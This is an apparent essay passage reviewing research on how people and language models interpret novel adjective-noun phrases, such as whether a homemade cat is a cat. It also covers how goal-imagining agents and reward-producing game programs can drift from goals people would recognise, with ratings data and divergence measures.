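*Are Colors Quanta of Light for Human Vision?* (2024) describes a more unusual reply. A research group in Brussels used the mathematics of quantum theory, in which two contributions can interfere, so that the combination scores higher than either part. This can reproduce the guppy's high rating. It seems less useful for predicting how people will rate a new combination, because people rate guppies highly as pet fish based on what they know about the fish that live in tanks. That knowledge comes from experience with pet fish, and it isn't in the prototype of a pet or of a fish.

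The distinction between cores and prototypes matches two standards for a goal: what the words literally mean and what the speaker wants. A tuna kept as a pet is literally a pet fish, but a person who asks a robot to buy a pet fish wants something like a goldfish. The reply by Laurence and Margolis may therefore account for the literal meaning of a new phrase but leave open what a speaker would want. An agent that has just composed the phrase has no experience of pet fish from which to work this out. A reward function that scored typicality by the minimum rule, with a pass mark of 0.75, would also reject the guppy, which everyone would accept as a pet fish. IMAGINE is partly protected from this problem because its partner labels sentences true or false and never rates how good an example something is.

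### Is a homemade cat a cat?

Philosophers mostly argue from a few examples and their own intuitions. Asking many people about many phrases provides a wider test. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) use ratings of 798 adjective-noun pairs, which they collected for a separate study. People answered questions of the form "Is a fake watch still a watch?" on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The pairs combine 102 nouns with 12 adjectives, half of them typically privative, and leave out combinations that make no sense. Of these pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text, so they were probably new to the people and to the language models that Ross and colleagues tested.

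Many of these new pairs got consistent answers, and overall the answers varied about as much as for common pairs. The disagreement came from particular combinations. Nobody thought that a counterfeit dollar bill was a dollar bill, but answers on whether a fake crowd is a crowd covered the whole scale. Answers on whether a "homemade cat" is a cat spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", although a homemade thing is normally still that kind of thing.

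People's answers probably vary in large part because they picture different things. A fake crowd could be paid actors pretending to be fans, who do form a crowd, or painted dummies on a film set, which arguably don't. To test the effect of context, the researchers wrote two settings of about 50 words for each of 28 pairs, one favouring each answer. The settings shifted people's ratings in the intended directions. The larger language models, such as Llama 3 70B, did about as well as people at giving the intended answer, and nearly all the models handled new pairs as well as common ones.

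Without a context, a model has to match a spread of human answers, because no single answer is correct. Ross and colleagues measured the mismatch by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ is the model's, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

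The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Ross and colleagues counted a model's answers as reasonably human-like if the divergence was at most 0.25. The best model, Llama 3 70B, met this standard for 75.3 per cent of the pairs.

The standard is fairly loose. If 60 per cent of people answer "definitely yes" and the model puts all its probability on that answer, the divergence is about 0.24, and the model passes despite putting no probability on the answers of the other 40 per cent. A model that puts all its probability on one answer fails only if more than about 42 per cent of people choose a different one. Some of the 75.3 per cent may therefore be pairs on which the model's answers were far more concentrated than people's. Most of the models also gave a stronger answer than people to the question in the paper's title, answering "definitely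 yes" where people tended to choose "probably yes".

The models had most trouble with phrases that divide people and with phrases in which an adjective has an unusual effect. Asked directly, Llama 3 70B answered with near certainty that a homemade cat is a cat. Ross and colleagues then had it write 12 short stories about a homemade cat and answer the question for each one. The stories featured knitted and cardboard cats, and the divergence between the model's answers and people's fell from 1.00 to 0.33. But over the whole dataset, this method matched people less often, on 61.4 per cent of the pairs. The stories drew on information about homemade cats that the model hadn't used in its direct answer, but asking for stories didn't reliably bring such information out.

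These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how such abilities have developed, though neither repeats the test. Dhar and colleagues compared 12 small models, none of them recent, on three tasks with adjectives and nouns. One task tests whether a model can tell that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were not consistently better. On another task, judging whether a sentence stays true when an adjective is added, the basic 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Yet a simple classifier could read the relevant information from the models' internal activity better than chance throughout, so a drop that large probably reflects how the model answers rather than what it can work out.

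*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a newer model, GPT-5.4, but it concerns grammar. It looks at adjectives like "asleep", which sound odd before a noun. The models avoided putting familiar adjectives of this type before nouns, as people do. People extended the pattern to invented adjectives, though less strongly. The models generally did not, possibly because they didn't recognize the invented words as belonging to the same type. A model that shares people's habits with known words may therefore not share them with new ones, but the result doesn't show that current models misjudge what new phrases mean.

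### Homemade money and homemade cookies

People might interpret new phrases by analogy with familiar ones, without combining the meanings of the words. For example, they could infer that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf because a counterfeit watch is still a watch and both are accessories. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) tested this possibility in two ways in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*

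They first wrote a program that stores people's ratings for 279 common pairs. For any other pair, it finds up to five stored pairs with similar words and combines their ratings. On the pairs missing from C4, the program's average divergence from people was 0.25 at best, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. Resampling the original human answers gave a divergence of 0.05, so chance variation among the dozen or so people who rated each pair explains little of the gap.

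Another 143 people then tried to reason by analogy about 96 pairs on which the earlier participants had largely agreed. They found an analogy 56 per cent of the time, and for most pairs it led them to answers similar to the earlier ones. For some pairs, it led to very different answers. The earlier participants had mostly denied that homemade money is money, for example, but people who used an analogy gave very different answers. Most homemade things, such as homemade cookies, are still what their name says, so an analogy with one of them wrongly suggests that homemade money is money. The harder it was to find an analogy for a pair, the further the resulting answers were from the original ones.

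Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy accounts for many judgements but not all, and that people, and probably the best models, also combine the meanings of the words. The evidence from individual pairs is weak. With at most 12 answers per pair, none of the differences between the two groups of people was statistically significant, and the researchers had picked nouns for "homemade" that were likely to cause trouble. In the case of homemade money, though, a person who knows what money is for can see without statistics why it matters who made it.

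IMAGINE's word-swapping rule is also a form of analogy, but it is cruder than the program's because it treats words as similar if they have ever filled the same slot. "Homemade cookies are cookies, so homemade money is money" goes wrong in much the same way as "lions can grow, so lamps can grow", by applying a familiar pattern to a noun it doesn't suit. People avoid the mistake by using what they know about money or lamps.

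### A beach ball and a bin

People's knowledge of objects also affects which goals they set. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) put people in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 usable games.

In the preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), the researchers translated each game by hand into a short program, a human-readable reward function that takes a record of somebody's play and returns a score. Each program specifies how to play and how to score, and some also specify how to arrange the room beforehand or when the game ends. The researchers excluded six games for being unclear or under-specified, and generally avoided games that required too much interpretation. People were therefore already more likely to agree on what the remaining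 goals meant.

The games relied heavily on a few building blocks. Of the 126 different structures researchers found in the programs, the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People combined the parts with care. Their games involved throwing balls, stacking blocks and sometimes throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. One player who wanted to throw a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, because it wouldn't fit inside. A rule that only replaced "dodgeball" with "beach ball" in a known game would have kept "in the bin" and produced an impossible goal.

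To generate new games, Davidson and colleagues gave each program $g$ a fitness score:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

Here $\phi(g)$ is a list of 89 features and $\theta$ is the list of their weights. Some features describe the program's structure, some estimate from records of real play whether the game is feasible, and others check whether its sections refer to the same things. The researchers trained the weights to make the human games score higher than versions of those games with parts replaced at random.

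A search procedure then changed and recombined programs. It sorted them into cells by the kinds of play they involved and kept the fittest program in each cell, which prevented it from producing many versions of the same good game. Half of the 2,000 resulting programs were fitter than the median human game.

One hundred other people rated a selection of games without knowing where the games came from. Some generated games shared a cell with a human game (near), and others came from cells with no human game (far). The figures are estimated differences, with standard errors, from a statistical model of the five-point ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

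| Quality | Human minus near | Human minus far |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 1.02 ± 0.27* |
| Human-like | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.40 ± 0.28* |
| Creative | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |

Raters responded to the near games much as they did to the human ones, but found the far games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The near games may still be slightly worse. For human-likeness, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so a gap half as large as the one for the far games remains possible. Agreement between raters was also fairly low, and the difference appears only on average. An empty cell doesn't prove that a game is alien to people either, since another 98 players might have filled some of those cells.

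Some of the far games had parts that made sense separately but not together. In one, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks. The score is the number of correct stacks minus four times the number of golf balls in the bin, so every successful throw loses points. A person who heard the rules would suspect a mistake, but an agent trained on this program would be rewarded exactly as the program specifies and would learn to avoid getting balls in the bin, which is half of the player's task.

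Games with higher fitness were rated more understandable, fun and human-like, but less creative. Selecting for human-likeness seems to favour the most typical games. An autotelic agent that filtered its imagined goals by such a fitness score would probably drop the golf-ball game, but it might also drop the unusual goals, which are the reason to imagine goals.

The method also requires goals that a single program can capture. Davidson and colleagues note that listeners may understand the same words differently, and that it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school". They suggest representing such a goal as a distribution over programs. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and doubt that reward functions alone can adequately represent goals, for people who give goals to machines or for autotelic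 agents.

### Goals far from anything described

The adjective-noun ratings suggest that people can agree about a goal nobody has ever mentioned. They would surely agree on what counts as growing a red cactus, even if they had never seen the phrase. The games suggest that agreement becomes less reliable as goals become less like the things people do, although the raters judged only the games themselves, not whether anyone had succeeded at one.

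IMAGINE stays close to what its partner has described because it changes only one word and never builds on goals it has invented. An agent like LMA3, which combines goals it has mastered into larger ones, can move further from such descriptions with each round. Every part may have a clear test of success while the whole has no point, as in the golf-ball game. Checking the parts separately would not reveal the problem, and neither would a language-model judge that only checks whether the agent achieved the goal as worded.

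When people disagree about a phrase, the usual idea of an accurate reward function breaks down. Suppose a share $q$ of people would say that a given result satisfies the goal. A reward of 1 agrees with $q$ of them and a reward of 0 with the rest, so the best possible agreement is

$$\max(q,\ 1 - q)$$

Suppose an agent sets itself the goal of gathering a fake crowd and arranges some mannequins, and seven out of 12 people accept the result. A yes-or-no reward can then agree with at most seven of them. If the agent could estimate $q$, it could use $q$ itself as the reward, and would then favour results that nearly everyone accepts, such as a crowd of hired actors. But a model's estimate of $q$ can be very poor, as Llama 3 70B's certainty about the homemade cat shows.

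Adding context may work better than estimating the disagreement. About 50 words of context were enough to shift people's answers about the same phrase in either direction. If an agent attached a short scene to each imagined goal, with a statement of what would count as success, people could object before it started practising. For "grasp red blue thing", the statement would have to specify whether the goal was an object with both colours, which Playground lacks, or an object with either. This would help with ambiguous goals, but it would do less for an agent like the one that went to the pencil when told to find "a not pencil", since people all agree on what that instruction means.
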